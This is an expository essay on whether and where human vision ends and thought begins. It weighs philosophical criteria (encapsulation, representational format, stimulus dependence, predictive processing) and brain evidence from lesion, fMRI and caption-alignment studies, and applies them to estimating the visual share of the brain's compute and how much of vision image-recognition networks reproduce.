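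Mental imagery gives the critics a stronger case. People can decide what to picture, and some experiments suggest that an image held in mind alters how they process what they are looking at. Several philosophers, including Block, who published a reply to Firestone and Scholl in 2016, count imagery as one of the clearest violations of encapsulation. Attention is another candidate, because people process a colour or direction of motion differently when a cue leads them to expect it. The philosopher E. J. Green regards this as a real influence of cognition on perception.

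Mandelbaum, who believes in modules, objects that Firestone and Scholl use "perception" for both visual processing, which is mostly unconscious, and the experience it produces. They ask why, if backpacks make hills look steeper, nobody sees the slope change while putting one on. Mandelbaum replies that a stable experience does not show that the processing behind it is encapsulated. The same objection applies to the Müller-Lyer illusion, which is also evidence about experience.

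Defenders of modules can accommodate many of these effects. The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that attention changes which parts of the input get priority but gives vision no access to the person's beliefs. Sam Clarke suggests that vision is a chain of modules, and that imagery can enter between them while each module still relies on its own store of information. Green's condition is looser. It allows thinking to adjust a feature that vision already represents, such as how yellow a banana looks, but not to add a new kind of feature. On this view, someone who learns to recognise Manzano bananas gains a new category in thought, not a new visual dimension. Clarke and Beck object that if beliefs can adjust how yellow something looks, it is unclear why they can't adjust the apparent length of the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

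Encapsulation thus survives in a weaker form than Fodor proposed. Thinking probably affects visual processing through attention and imagery, but there is little good evidence that the visual system can access arbitrary beliefs and use them to make inferences.

### Block's border between two kinds of representation

Block accepts that thought influences vision considerably, but he still defends a border between them because he defines it by format, the structure of the representations on either side, rather than by what information can pass. An editor who tells a photographer what to shoot strongly influences the result, but it is still a photograph and not a paragraph of text. Similarly, a belief could affect what someone sees, and the result would still be a perception rather than a belief.

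Block argues that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. "Iconic" roughly means picture-like, but Block defines it more exactly. A family of representations is iconic if larger differences in the world produce larger differences in the representations, larger changes in a representation make larger changes in what it represents, and relations among the representations mirror relations among the things represented. A mercury thermometer is iconic in this sense because a taller column stands for a higher temperature. The words "red" and "green" are not, because nothing about the words corresponds to the distance between the colours. Gross explains in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization* that a representation can meet this definition without looking like a picture. For example, brain cells could represent how loud a sound is by how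 often they fire.

Block calls a representation propositional if a person can use it in reasoning, which requires logical structure. People can think that a ball is red or green, or that it is not red, but they can't see it as "red or green" or as "not red". Concepts are the elements of propositions, so if perception contains no propositions, it contains no concepts either. Thought typically has both, although it can also use images.

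Block uses experimental signs to distinguish what people see from what they only judge. One is adaptation, the change in how things look after long exposure to something similar. After a person stares at a large number of dots for 30 seconds, the next group of dots looks less numerous than it otherwise would. Block infers that people see number, and he concludes the same about causation and emotional expressions. People can tell at a glance that a necklace is expensive, but they do not adapt to expensiveness, so he attributes that judgment to thought.

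Another sign is binocular rivalry. If one eye is shown a house and the other a face, the viewer sees them in alternation, never as a mixture. Block takes this as further evidence that perception cannot represent "a house or a face". Mandelbaum replies, as before, that the alternation occurs in conscious experience, and unconscious visual processing might still use an "or".

These signs do not define perception, since a creature could conceivably see without adapting. In *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, Firestone and Phillips (2023) question whether the signs are reliable even in people. They ask whether every property that people see produces adaptation, and whether thinking never does. They also ask whether the signs would apply to artificial systems, which matters for testing a computer model of vision with them.

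Block's evidence that perception lacks concepts comes partly from infants. Before about eleven months, babies who watch a red object pass behind a screen often show no surprise when a green one comes out, although they look longer if a duck goes in and a truck comes out. Their eyes go to a red disc on a green background, so they can see colour. Block concludes that they see colours without applying colour concepts, and that adults have kept this way of seeing. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* rejects this argument, and with it Block's case against the view that sorting colours into categories already involves concepts.

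### Whether "dog" is already a thought

An image classifier outputs a category such as "dog", so it matters whether human vision does too. Mandelbaum thinks it does. "Dog" belongs to what psychologists call the basic level, between general categories such as "animal" and specific ones such as "poodle". Things in the same basic category tend to have similar shapes, and people usually classify them faster and more accurately at this level than at others.

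People can do this after very brief exposures. In experiments by Mary Potter and colleagues, they could detect a basic-level category in a series of twelve pictures shown for 13 milliseconds each. Block objected that later experimenters had failed to get the result at 13 milliseconds when they followed the pictures with certain patterns, which interrupt further processing. Mandelbaum answered that the result held at 13 milliseconds with two of the four kinds of pattern, at 27 with a third and at 53 with the last, all of which are very short exposures.

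Exposure time is weak evidence because the brain can keep working after the picture has left the screen. Mandelbaum prefers the finding that people know an object's basic category, such as "dog", as soon as they can tell that they have seen anything at all. More specific categories take longer. If recognising a dog required an extra step after seeing, we would expect it to take longer than detecting that something was there. But the delay might be too short to detect, so the finding does not rule out a very fast judgement.

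Mandelbaum also argues from the purpose of vision. If a snake detector output only a long curved shape, the person would still have to work out the danger, so to be useful it should output the concept "snake". Block can reply that a nonconceptual representation might be enough to make someone jump back. He allows for perceptual categories that are not concepts, so the two disagree about whether the visual category "dog" can be used directly in reasoning.

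Others don't assign perception a single format. Quilty-Dunn argues in *Perceptual Pluralism* that perception delivers several kinds of representation. Part of his evidence comes from object files, the representations people use to track moving things. He and Green hold that these are at least partly language-like. Block replies in *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File* that the term conflates an iconic representation in perception with a conceptual, partly language-like one in thought and working memory. Berger and Rosenthal (2025) hold in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* that perceiving combines sensory qualities with conceptual content, which would make concepts part of seeing itself.

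### Thinking in images

Block's account also faces a converse objection, because a lot of thinking seems to be iconic. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (Hill, 2024) argues that much of cognition depends by its nature on iconic representations. For example, someone might picture a sofa to decide whether it will fit through a doorway. Block replies that thought can use an image inside a "cognitive envelope". The concepts that accompany the image make the whole a piece of thinking, but the image remains iconic, just as oil and vinegar remain separate in a salad dressing. He adds that being iconic is part of the nature of perception but not of thought, even if thoughts sometimes use images.

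Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, doubts that thought always requires propositions. A long-tailed hummingbird may fly more than half a kilometre to a flower. If it returns too soon, the flower has no nectar, and if it waits too long, a rival may have emptied the flower. To time its return, the bird needs to combine how fast the flower refills with how long ago it last visited. In experiments with artificial flowers, hummingbirds timed their visits in this way. Beck argues that they could do so using only quantities that vary by degrees, as the height of the column in a thermometer does. The flower is out of sight, so this is not perception, and it doesn't seem to require propositions.

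Beck concludes that Block has found the border between perception and propositional thought, not thought in general. He compares this to explaining how a hotel differs from a youth hostel by describing a seven-star hotel with a butler and a limousine. At one point Block comes close to agreeing, when he suggests that it might be best to contrast perception with propositional and conceptual cognition. That would preserve his border but leave the hummingbird's calculation and the sofa unclassified.

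Beck and others also draw on infants, who appear to reason before they show much grasp of logic. An article by Bai and colleagues, reported in *Core Perception* (Bownds, 2025), could weaken that evidence. Its title describes infants' precocious reasoning as "sophisticated perceiving". If that description is right, some of what looked like iconic thought in infants is perception, though the hummingbird's unseen flowers would remain a problem.

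But some things that people see do not seem iconic by Block's definition. Beck made this objection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and Gross made it independently. Brightness comes in degrees, but being a face apparently does not. One face may be larger or more typical than another, but hardly more of a face. Gross considers several replies that Block could make. One is that vision might represent "face" by degrees even though the ordinary concept is all-or-nothing. Another is to drop the requirement of degrees and require only that the representations form a space that mirrors relations among the things represented. Both replies have problems, and the second has trouble with very general categories such as "object", which do not seem to belong to any such space. Block published further responses to Beck, Gross and other critics in 2025.

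### Does seeing need something to look at?

Beck's own criterion is simpler. Perception depends on present stimulation of the senses, and thought does not. People can't see in the dark, but they can still remember, imagine and reason. Block considers this approach "pre-scientific" because it does not uncover a hidden nature. Beck replies that no hidden property separates carnivores from herbivores either, yet biologists learn a lot about a newly discovered dinosaur by finding out which it was.

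Block also objects that a judgement made on the spot, such as "that is red", depends on the stimulus just as much as the perception does. Beck distinguishes what starts a state from what keeps it going. Someone who looks at Times Square and then closes their eyes stops seeing it but can keep the judgements they formed about it, because those judgements needed light on the retina to start but not to continue.

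Beck and O'Callaghan have since revised the account so that seeing and thinking can overlap. In their version, a capacity is perceptual if someone can exercise it in a way that depends on a stimulus, and cognitive if someone can exercise it without one. Some capacities are both. Beck compares them to the vice president of the United States, who belongs to both the executive and the legislative branch.

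One of their examples is the sense of approximate number, which lets people see roughly how many jellybeans are on a counter and also contributes to sums done in the head. In a brain-imaging study that Beck cites, people who judged whether 4 + 5 is closer to 8 or to 3 used a region in the parietal cortex, while exact sums involved other regions. So sums done with closed eyes are a less pure case of central intelligence than they might seem.

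### The case against any sharp line

Some theorists deny that there is a border between seeing and thinking. Their best-known argument comes from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts, at many levels, the signals it is about to receive. Low levels predict details that change quickly, such as where an edge will fall in the next moment. Higher levels predict more abstract things that change more slowly, such as whether there is a dog in the garden. Each level sends its predictions down and receives back mainly the errors, which it uses to improve the next prediction.

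This is a more serious challenge than a list of top-down effects. If every level does the same kind of work and differs from its neighbours only in timescale and abstraction, there is no level at which seeing becomes thinking. The philosopher Andy Clark concluded in 2013 that the lines between perception and cognition were becoming "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing". The theory can even accommodate the Müller-Lyer illusion, because a viewer's belief that the two lines are equal may be too weak to override expectations that a lifetime of looking has built into the lower levels.

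Predictive processing is controversial, and it might be true without abolishing the border. Clarke and Beck report an objection by the philosopher Fiona Macpherson that the exchanges the theory describes may take place between brain states the person has no access to. If so, a signal from a higher level to a lower one would not be a belief influencing an experience. Block's border also allows higher levels to influence vision, so a defender of predictive processing would also have to show that the format stays the same at every level.

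A distinction can be real even if some cases are unclear. Clarke and Beck point out that there may be no answer to which country a certain pebble on the border between Canada and the United States belongs to, but the countries are still distinct. Such a distinction helps with estimating the brain's compute only if the unclear zone is narrow. A zone that included face recognition, naming and visual imagination would be too large to ignore.

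### An edge, a face, a dog, and a dog that I love

At the University of Glasgow's *Workshop on Attention, perception and cognition* (2026), the philosopher Jack Lyons argued that philosophers' efforts to explain the distinction had tended to muddy it. The criteria do agree quite well at the extremes, and most of the trouble is in the middle. Applied to four cases, they give roughly these results:

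| Case | Fodor: encapsulation | Block: format | Beck: dependence on a stimulus | Predictive processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edge | Seeing | Seeing | Seeing while it is in view, thinking when imagined | Low level |
| A face | Seeing | Seeing, if "face" can be iconic | Seeing while it is in view, thinking when imagined | Intermediate level |
| "Dog" | Seeing, if vision stores basic categories | The appearance is seen, the concept is thought | Thinking, if the label lasts after the eyes close | Higher level |
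| "Dog that I love" | Thinking | Thinking | Thinking, since it lasts after the dog has gone | Higher still, with effects on lower levels |

Almost everybody counts an edge as something people see, but even in this case there is a question about where seeing begins. Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, holds that the earliest results of visual processing only register information. They can't be accurate or inaccurate as representations of the world, so he does not count them as perception. On that view, some of the retinal processing in Moravec's compute estimate comes before seeing.

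Fodor's followers and Block would both count recognising a face as part of vision, but for different reasons. For Fodor's followers, faces are a traditional example of something that has its own module, and people can turn their eyes to a face within about 100 milliseconds, even when told to look for a vehicle. Block thinks that people see a face as a face, not merely as an arrangement of colours and lines. Part of his evidence for this kind of high-level perception is associative agnosia, a disorder in which patients can group the parts of what they see more or less normally but can't recognise the object. A few philosophers think that people see only colours and shapes and judge the rest, so they would end vision before the face is recognised.

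The criteria differ most clearly in how they classify the label "dog". If Mandelbaum is right, a classifier that labels a photograph "dog" reproduces one output of human vision. If Block is right, the label corresponds to a concept, which belongs to thought, while vision produces the detailed, graded appearance of the dog. The classifier would then go beyond vision while omitting most of what vision produces, so it would be hard to assign it a task share. Some AI researchers instead define perception by a model's inputs and outputs, which avoids the question of format.

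"Dog that I love" counts as thought by all three positive criteria, because it depends on a shared history and a feeling, and the attachment lasts when the dog is out of sight. Adaptation suggests the same if love is like expensiveness in this respect, which is a guess. "Child in danger" is less certain. An encapsulated system could not use the fact that small children can't swim, but it might pick out a small figure close to an edge, and a person might learn to react to that pattern without further reasoning.

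None of the criteria identifies a specific piece of brain tissue, and some would be easier than others to turn into a value for v. With encapsulation, researchers could at least look for regions whose processing does not draw on the person's beliefs. The format of representations, which is Block's criterion, could vary within a single region. If Beck and O'Callaghan are right, the same tissue can belong to both seeing and thinking, so their shares of the brain may add up to more than 100%.

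## Where in the brain does visual processing end?

Signals from the eyes continue beyond the visual cortex, into areas that also support memory and language. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* describes the main route in macaques. V4 passes signals to the rear part of the inferior temporal cortex, which passes them to the front part, called TE. From there they reach the perirhinal cortex, a strip on the inner side of the temporal lobe, then the entorhinal cortex next to it, and finally the hippocampus. If vision ends at a single point on this route, the obvious candidate is the step from TE to the perirhinal cortex, because researchers have long associated the areas after that step with memory.

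Some visual information reaches the memory areas without passing through TE, the last stage of the ventral stream. V4 connects directly to the parahippocampal cortex, another area near the hippocampus, and signals from the dorsal stream get there through the parietal cortex.

### Does the perirhinal cortex see or remember?

On the traditional view, TE finishes visual processing and the perirhinal cortex helps to store the result. *It does not look odd to me* describes a rival theory, in which the ventral stream and the memory areas form one continuous stream, with no point where seeing stops and remembering starts. Areas towards the back represent simple features, the perirhinal cortex represents the complicated combinations of features that make up whole objects, and the hippocampus represents spatial scenes. On this theory, amnesia after damage to the memory areas might result partly from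 poor representations of complicated things.

Eldridge, Matsumoto and colleagues tested the traditional view by operating on monkeys in *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE* (2018). They trained the monkeys to sort pictures into cats and dogs, including blends such as 90% cat and 10% dog, in a task that did not require short-term memory. Monkeys that had lost TE on both sides of the brain were badly impaired when they first saw a new set of pictures. Monkeys that had lost the rhinal cortex, which includes the perirhinal and entorhinal areas, did about as well as monkeys that had not had an operation. This seemed to show that visual processing ends immediately after TE.

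Eldridge later helped weaken that conclusion. Bonnen, Eldridge and Davachi (2023), in *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, asked whether the cat and dog pictures were hard enough to tell apart to need the perirhinal cortex. They modelled the ventral stream with a neural network trained to classify objects, and took its responses from a layer that resembles the inferior temporal cortex. They then fitted a linear rule that used those responses to decide between "cat" and "dog".

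The rule's output closely matched the monkeys' choices. When the researchers averaged over pictures with the same proportion of dog, it explained 98% of the variation in choices for the three intact monkeys and 99% for the three without rhinal cortex. If the ventral stream can do the task alone, removing the next area should make no difference, whatever that area does. The surgery therefore can't show whether the perirhinal cortex contributes to vision.

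Studies of people provide better evidence that the perirhinal cortex contributes to visual discrimination. On a different set of pictures, 297 people with no perirhinal damage outperformed both the network and a linear rule applied to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. In related experiments, the network performed about as well as people with perirhinal damage. Something beyond the ventral stream seems to improve visual discrimination in healthy people, and the perirhinal cortex is a reasonable candidate. But a linear rule is only one way to use the information in the inferior temporal cortex, and people could outperform it for reasons unrelated to the perirhinal cortex.

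The match with the monkeys also has limits. On individual pictures, the network's choices differed from each monkey's more than the monkeys' differed from one another. Even a rule applied to the raw pixels reproduced the average results quite well, because neighbouring blends of the same cat and dog look alike. When Bonnen and colleagues tested each rule on blends of animals it had not been fitted to, the pixel rule became useless, but the network's rule still accounted for 87% to 88% of the variation.

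Brain imaging is consistent with the human results. In *Perirhinal Contributions to Human Visual Perception*, Devlin and Price (2007) gave healthy volunteers a task originally developed for monkeys. The perirhinal cortex became active when the volunteers had to combine features into a representation of an object that would hold from any viewpoint, but not when colour or a simple shape was enough. Parts of the inferior temporal cortex showed the same pattern, but the entorhinal cortex did not. However, the entorhinal cortex may have some visual role too, because in *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022) linked both the perirhinal and entorhinal cortex to how similar people judge members of the same category to look.

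A border immediately after TE therefore looks a little too early. Including the perirhinal cortex would barely change v, the share of the brain that counts as visual, or an estimate of the brain's compute, because the perirhinal cortex is small. The areas that represent the meaning of what people see are much larger.

### Where films give way to stories

Popham (2021), in *Investigating Relationships Between Semantic Representations in the Human Brain*, looked for the place where the brain stops responding to pictures and starts responding to words. Eleven participants watched short silent film clips in one experiment and listened to people tell stories about their own lives in another. Both experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity.

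To compare the two, Popham needed a common measure of meaning. An observer labelled the objects and actions in every second of film. Popham then represented each label, and each word in the stories, as a list of 985 numbers based on which other words it tends to appear near in a large collection of text. Popham estimated, separately for films and stories, which meanings raised or lowered activity in each small block of brain tissue.

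The films activated areas in the visual cortex, and the stories activated areas immediately in front of it. Areas on either side of the border matched in meaning. For example, areas that responded to buildings and streets on film lay just behind areas that responded to spoken words about places. The same was true of body parts in all eleven people. For faces, the pattern appeared in everyone's left hemisphere but in only seven people's right hemisphere.

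Popham then searched for such transitions at thousands of points within 50 millimetres of the edge of the occipital lobe, the rear part of the brain. At each point, Popham checked 25-millimetre strips of cortex running in every direction for any where, along their length, the response to a meaning on film faded while the response to the same meaning in stories grew. All eleven people had significant transitions along almost the entire border of the visual cortex. Popham had developed the method on five of them and applied it unchanged to the other six, which makes it less likely that the method was tailored to produce the result.

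Gallant Lab's *Visual and linguistic semantic representations are aligned at the border* (2021), a summary of the published study, describes the two networks as "smoothly joined to form one contiguous map". The join has some width, and when Popham shortened the strips to 10 millimetres, the results became noisier, apparently because the transition is hard to detect over so short a distance. The distinction also fails in parts of the parietal cortex, where the same blocks responded to similar meanings in films and in stories, much as Beck and O'Callaghan's account would allow.

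This border is probably the best anatomical candidate for the end of vision, because researchers can locate it in individual people and it runs most of the way round the visual cortex. But it separates two sources of information, and the subject matter is the same on both sides. An area that responds to the word "street" may not be involved in reasoning about streets. Anyone who places the end of vision here still has to decide how to classify the tissue in front of the border, which represents meaning and may belong to neither vision nor central intelligence.

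Popham notes that the prefrontal cortex's activity during films and stories depends on what they are about, and that attention can change which meanings it responds to. Many researchers nevertheless regard it as an area that controls how people use knowledge, without representing particular meanings itself. The prefrontal cortex is therefore another reason we can't identify the brain's thinking areas just by looking for tissue whose activity doesn't depend on content.

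Popham could not obtain good signals from the anterior (front) temporal lobe. This gap is important because, according to one influential theory, information from all the senses has to come together there. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are when their anterior temporal lobes degenerate. Popham suggests that the border provides many parallel connections between what people see and the corresponding concepts, while the anterior temporal lobe gives access to memory. The matching areas are close together, which makes direct connections likely, but fMRI can't show that the connections exist.

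Some evidence from language supports a separation between vision and general intelligence. In *People can understand descriptions of motion without activating visual motion brain regions*, Dravida, Saxe and Bedny (2013) had people compare verbs such as "to bounce" and "to look", and judge whether passages about moving or thinking were plausible. They separately located each person's visual motion areas using moving dots and animated figures. People understood the descriptions of movement without activating these areas.

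Other visual areas seem to be less strictly visual. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports earlier work with decoders, programs that infer from brain activity what a person is looking at or reading about. Decoders trained on activity in high-level visual areas worked well for both photographs and written captions. Reading about a scene must therefore produce some of the same patterns in those areas as seeing one.

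### Captions that predict visual activity

Related research suggests that vision itself may produce something close to a description. *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2022) used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. Other people had written captions for the photographs. A neural network converted each caption into 512 numbers, so that captions with similar meanings received similar numbers.

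The researchers then found that photographs with similar captions also produced similar patterns of activity across a wide network of brain areas. The captions matched these patterns better than lists of the objects in each photograph did. Captions contain information that the lists leave out, such as whether a tiger is sleepy or running towards the viewer.

Doerig and colleagues also worked in the other direction, predicting a caption's numbers from a person's brain activity. They then searched 3.1 million sentences for the closest match, which often described the photograph accurately. They proposed that the visual system's main purpose might be to produce rich descriptions of scenes. In the 2025 version, *High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned*, they concluded that the numbers language models assign to captions account for much of the complex information the brain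 extracts from images.

The line between seeing and thinking may lie further forward in the brain than many compute estimates assume. Recognising that a tiger is running towards you is similar to recognising that a child is in danger, and both could be outputs of vision. If so, an image classifier that only names the tiger reproduces a smaller part of what the visual cortex does than those estimates assume.

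In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) examined the same recordings more closely. They focused on the 906 photographs that all eight people had seen and on the brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies and places. Besides the human captions, they used captions from five vision-language models (AI models that take in images and text and answer in text). They converted all the captions into numbers with language models trained only on text, to keep visual information out of that step.

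With human captions, which averaged 11 words, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.29 in the face areas, 0.32 in the place areas and 0.34 in the body areas. The best machine-written captions averaged about 30 words and raised these figures to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.37. These captions predicted activity almost as well as features that image networks extracted directly from the photographs. Even a correlation of 0.37 explains only about 14% of the variation, though some of the rest is measurement noise that no model could predict.

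The results could arise even if these areas don't represent the world in something like language. A photograph whose caption mentions a freight train will usually contain long straight edges and a landscape, so the caption would help to predict an area's activity even if the area responded only to shapes. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues found in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that language models also predict visual responses in monkeys, which have no language.

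*Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It used three sets of fMRI recordings to trace how visual representations change from one brain area to the next, and found two pathways that were similar from person to person. One mostly carried information about the layout of scenes, the other about people and living things. The successive layers of vision networks reproduced this organisation, but those of language models did not. A caption may summarise the information in a high-level area quite well, but the brain seems to produce that information through visual processing.

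Doerig and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network to convert photographs into the numbers that represent their captions. The network predicted brain activity better than the caption numbers did in a wide range of areas. They concluded that these areas contain a mixture of visual and semantic (meaning-related) information.

The eight people had to say whether they had seen each photograph before. Nobody had asked them to describe anything, which Doerig and colleagues took as evidence that the brain extracts such meanings automatically. But some people may have silently put the scenes into words to help remember them.

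Popham's results are compatible with the caption studies, because a visual area can contain the information a caption would express and still not respond when someone hears the caption. Together they make it reasonable to count both the objects in a scene and the relations between them as part of vision. They provide much less support for counting inferences that depend on facts outside the picture, such as the fact that small children can't swim.

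### Movement, position and other signals in V1

The visual areas near the front seem to contain a good deal of meaning, and several experiments Carlsmith describes suggest that even V1 contains more than information from the eyes. In one, mice looked at photographs while moving spontaneously. Their movements predicted activity in V1, and the neurons that responded to the movements were the same ones that responded to the photographs.

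In another experiment, mice moved along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places. V1 responded differently to the same landmark depending on where the mouse thought it was. The image did not contain that information, so it must have come from elsewhere in the brain.

Results from mice may not apply to people. Movement signals appear to be much weaker in the visual cortex of monkeys, whose visual system is more like ours. If so, the mouse results are not good evidence that a large part of human V1 is used to control or track the body.

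But images do not account for most of the activity in monkey V1 either. In a study that Carlsmith cites, researchers recorded from 307 neurons. The images explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only 166 of them, and the average for those 166 was about 28%. The average for all 307 must therefore have been between about 15% and 22%.

We can't treat the remaining variation as thinking, because neurons fire somewhat differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and part of the difference is random. Some of the other 141 neurons may also respond to things the pictures did not contain. For instance, V1 has neurons that detect the direction of motion, and still photographs are a poor test of them. Still, the figures show that we can't count all of V1's activity as work needed to process an image.

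V1 also fills in missing information. When two patterns of stripes tilted at different angles flash in alternation, people may see a single pattern rotating between them. Researchers could reconstruct the angle halfway between the two from fMRI recordings of V1, even though that angle never appeared on the screen. A simple image classifier does nothing like this. Most people would still call this filling-in seeing, since the viewer sees the result and it doesn't seem to depend on the viewer's beliefs.

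Signals about meaning may also reach V1. Doerig and colleagues found that captions matched activity better than lists of objects did, even in early visual areas. They also compared two versions of their caption network, one of which had backward connections as well as forward ones. Both predicted activity in high-level areas equally well, but the version with backward connections predicted activity in early areas better. We would expect this if the brain works out the meaning of a scene in later areas and sends it back. The evidence is indirect, though, because backward connections also give the network more steps to process the image.

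These experiments concern which signals reach V1, a separate question from the psychological debate over whether beliefs change what people see. A signal about position might help V1 interpret an image without giving it access to the animal's beliefs in general. The signals matter for estimates of compute mainly because they weaken the link between a brain area and a task. An estimate that counts every neuron in V1 as visual also includes whatever those neurons do with movement, position and meaning.

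### Visual cortex in people blind from birth

In people born blind, the areas that normally process images respond to language and mathematics. The label "visual" therefore describes what these areas do in sighted people, and their location in the brain does not determine their function.

It is less clear what the tissue does with language. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* tests two possibilities. The tissue may still process shape, movement and spatial layout, and respond to words because many of them name things with physical properties. In that case, it should mainly distinguish between concrete words. If it has instead taken on grammar, it should distinguish nouns from verbs whatever they mean. The experiment used nouns and verbs from several categories of meaning and controlled for differences in how the words sound.

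If the tissue still processes shape and space without input from the eyes, it is doing part of its usual job, and the line between seeing and thinking may be partly built into the brain. If it processes grammar, the same piece of cortex can serve either vision or thought, depending on what information reaches it as the brain develops.

Neither possibility means that the visual cortex handles grammar or arithmetic in people who can see. A brain area's response during a task also doesn't prove that the person needs that area to do the task. Popham suggests mapping the story areas in front of the visual cortex in people blind from birth as a further test. If these areas are arranged differently from those in sighted people, visual experience probably helps to organise the neighbouring areas that represent meaning.

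The evidence from blindness modestly supports an assumption behind scaling up from vision, that tissue used for thinking takes about as much compute to imitate as tissue used for seeing. If the same piece of cortex can serve either purpose, its circuits are probably fairly general. But imitating a given circuit might take far more compute for one task than for another, so the evidence doesn't show that the two amounts are equal.

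Blindness also shows that v, the visual fraction of the brain, can be defined by anatomy or by function. A person blind from birth has a visual cortex like anyone else's, but the fraction of their brain that functions visually is zero. Their brain is still about the same size as a sighted person's, and they can reason just as well.

### How much of the brain is visual?

Carlsmith's figure of 1% to 10% for v is a share of all the brain's neurons, most of which are in the cerebellum. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the whole cortex only about 16 billion, so v would be less than a fifth even if every neuron in the cortex were visual.

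The choice of measure therefore matters as much as where one draws the border. The table below gives each region's share of the brain's neurons (using Carlsmith's round total of 100 billion), of the cortex's neurons, and of the cortex's volume. The volume shares are estimates that assume visual areas have three times as many neurons per cubic centimetre as the rest of the cortex.

| Region counted as visual | Neurons | Share of the brain's neurons | Share of the cortex's neurons | Share of the cortex's volume |
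|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 only (narrow) | 0.3 to 3 billion | 0.3% to 3% | 2% to 19% | 0.6% to 7% |
| All visual cortex (wide) | 1 to 10 billion | 1% to 10% | 6% to 63% | 2% to 36% |
| The entire cortex (upper limit) | 16 billion | 16% | 100% | 100% |

The factor of three is only an illustration, but visual areas seem to be unusually dense with neurons. In one comparison that Carlsmith cites, V1 had 1.2 to 3.5 times the neuron density of other cortical areas, and V2's density was the closest to V1's. If visual areas were no denser than the rest of the cortex, their share of its volume would equal their share of its neurons. Since the cortex is a folded sheet of fairly even thickness, their share of its area should be roughly similar to their share of its volume.

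The neuron counts are uncertain. The low figure for V1 comes from a 1995 estimate, and Carlsmith suspects it could be too low by up to a factor of ten. According to more recent counts, chimpanzees have between 0.7 and 1.5 billion neurons in V1 and about 0.8 billion in V2. Carlsmith doubles the V2 figure to allow for the larger human cortex. Doubling the V1 figure as well gives a human total of 3 to 4.6 billion neurons for the two areas, or 3% to 5% of the neurons in the brain.

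The human visual areas may have grown less than the rest of the cortex, which would make this estimate too high. But even the undoubled chimpanzee count for V1 and V2 is at least 1.5 billion neurons, which is above the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the entire human visual cortex. The top of that range, ten billion neurons, also looks doubtful because it would be more than half of the cortex, which Carlsmith thinks seems high from pictures of the brain. Perhaps 3% to 8% of the brain's neurons would fit this evidence better, though nobody has counted the whole region.

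Counting synapses would probably give vision a larger share than counting neurons, because most of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells (about 50 billion), which have comparatively few synapses each. The cerebellum also uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy, and the cortex makes up about 82% of the brain's mass. If synapses are spread fairly evenly through the cortex, vision's share of cortical synapses should be close to its share of cortical volume. Carlsmith gives no direct count of synapses in the visual cortex.

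Synapses are arguably a better basis for estimating compute than neurons. In the mechanistic method, much of the computation comes from spikes arriving at synapses, so a neuron with few synapses contributes little. If the visual cortex contains 5 billion neurons, it has 5% of the brain's neurons but about 31% of the cortex's. If its neurons are also packed three times as densely as those in the rest of the cortex, it occupies about 13% of the cortex's volume and accounts for 11% of the brain's mass. In this example, using its share of mass instead of its share of neurons would roughly double v and roughly halve any whole-brain estimate scaled up from vision.

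Kording suggests that vision takes up roughly half of the brain's hardware. That can't mean half of its neurons, because the cerebellum alone has more than half of them. For vision to take up half of the brain's mass, visual areas would have to fill about 60% of the cortex's volume, well above the 36% they fill under the wide definition in the table. Also counting the areas in front of Popham's border, where the brain represents the meaning of what people see and hear, would bring the share closer to half.

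## How much of human vision does an image-recognition network reproduce?

Even with an exact value for v, the estimate would still depend on two inputs that Carlsmith largely made up: the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to a network's task (s) and the factor by which the network's compute must grow to match human performance on that task (g). Neuroscientists have compared image-recognition networks with recordings from the visual cortex for more than a decade. A close match might suggest that a network does much of what the cortex does, which would be evidence for a large s.

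### Fitting a network to recorded neurons

In the usual test, researchers show pictures to a monkey and record how strongly its neurons respond to each one. They put the same pictures through a network and record the numbers, called features, that one of its internal layers produces. For each neuron, they fit a weighted sum of the features to its responses, then use those weights to predict its responses to new pictures. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) used 2,560 pictures and 168 electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex. They fitted the weights on 90% of the pictures, tested them on the other 10%, and repeated the procedure ten times.

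A neuron's response to the same picture varies, so researchers show some pictures repeatedly to estimate the noise ceiling, the best possible score. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses recordings from two monkeys that saw 100 test pictures about 30 times each. The median ceiling in the inferior temporal cortex was a correlation of 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other. Studies usually report scores relative to this ceiling or as a percentage of the explainable variance, the variation that remains after removing noise.

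Carlsmith cites two results that were state of the art at the time. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues used a network trained to categorise objects to predict 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues used another network trained to label objects to predict 51.6% of the explainable variance in V1. A small network they trained directly on the V1 recordings reached 49.8%, so training on object labels was at least as useful for predicting V1 as training on the recordings.

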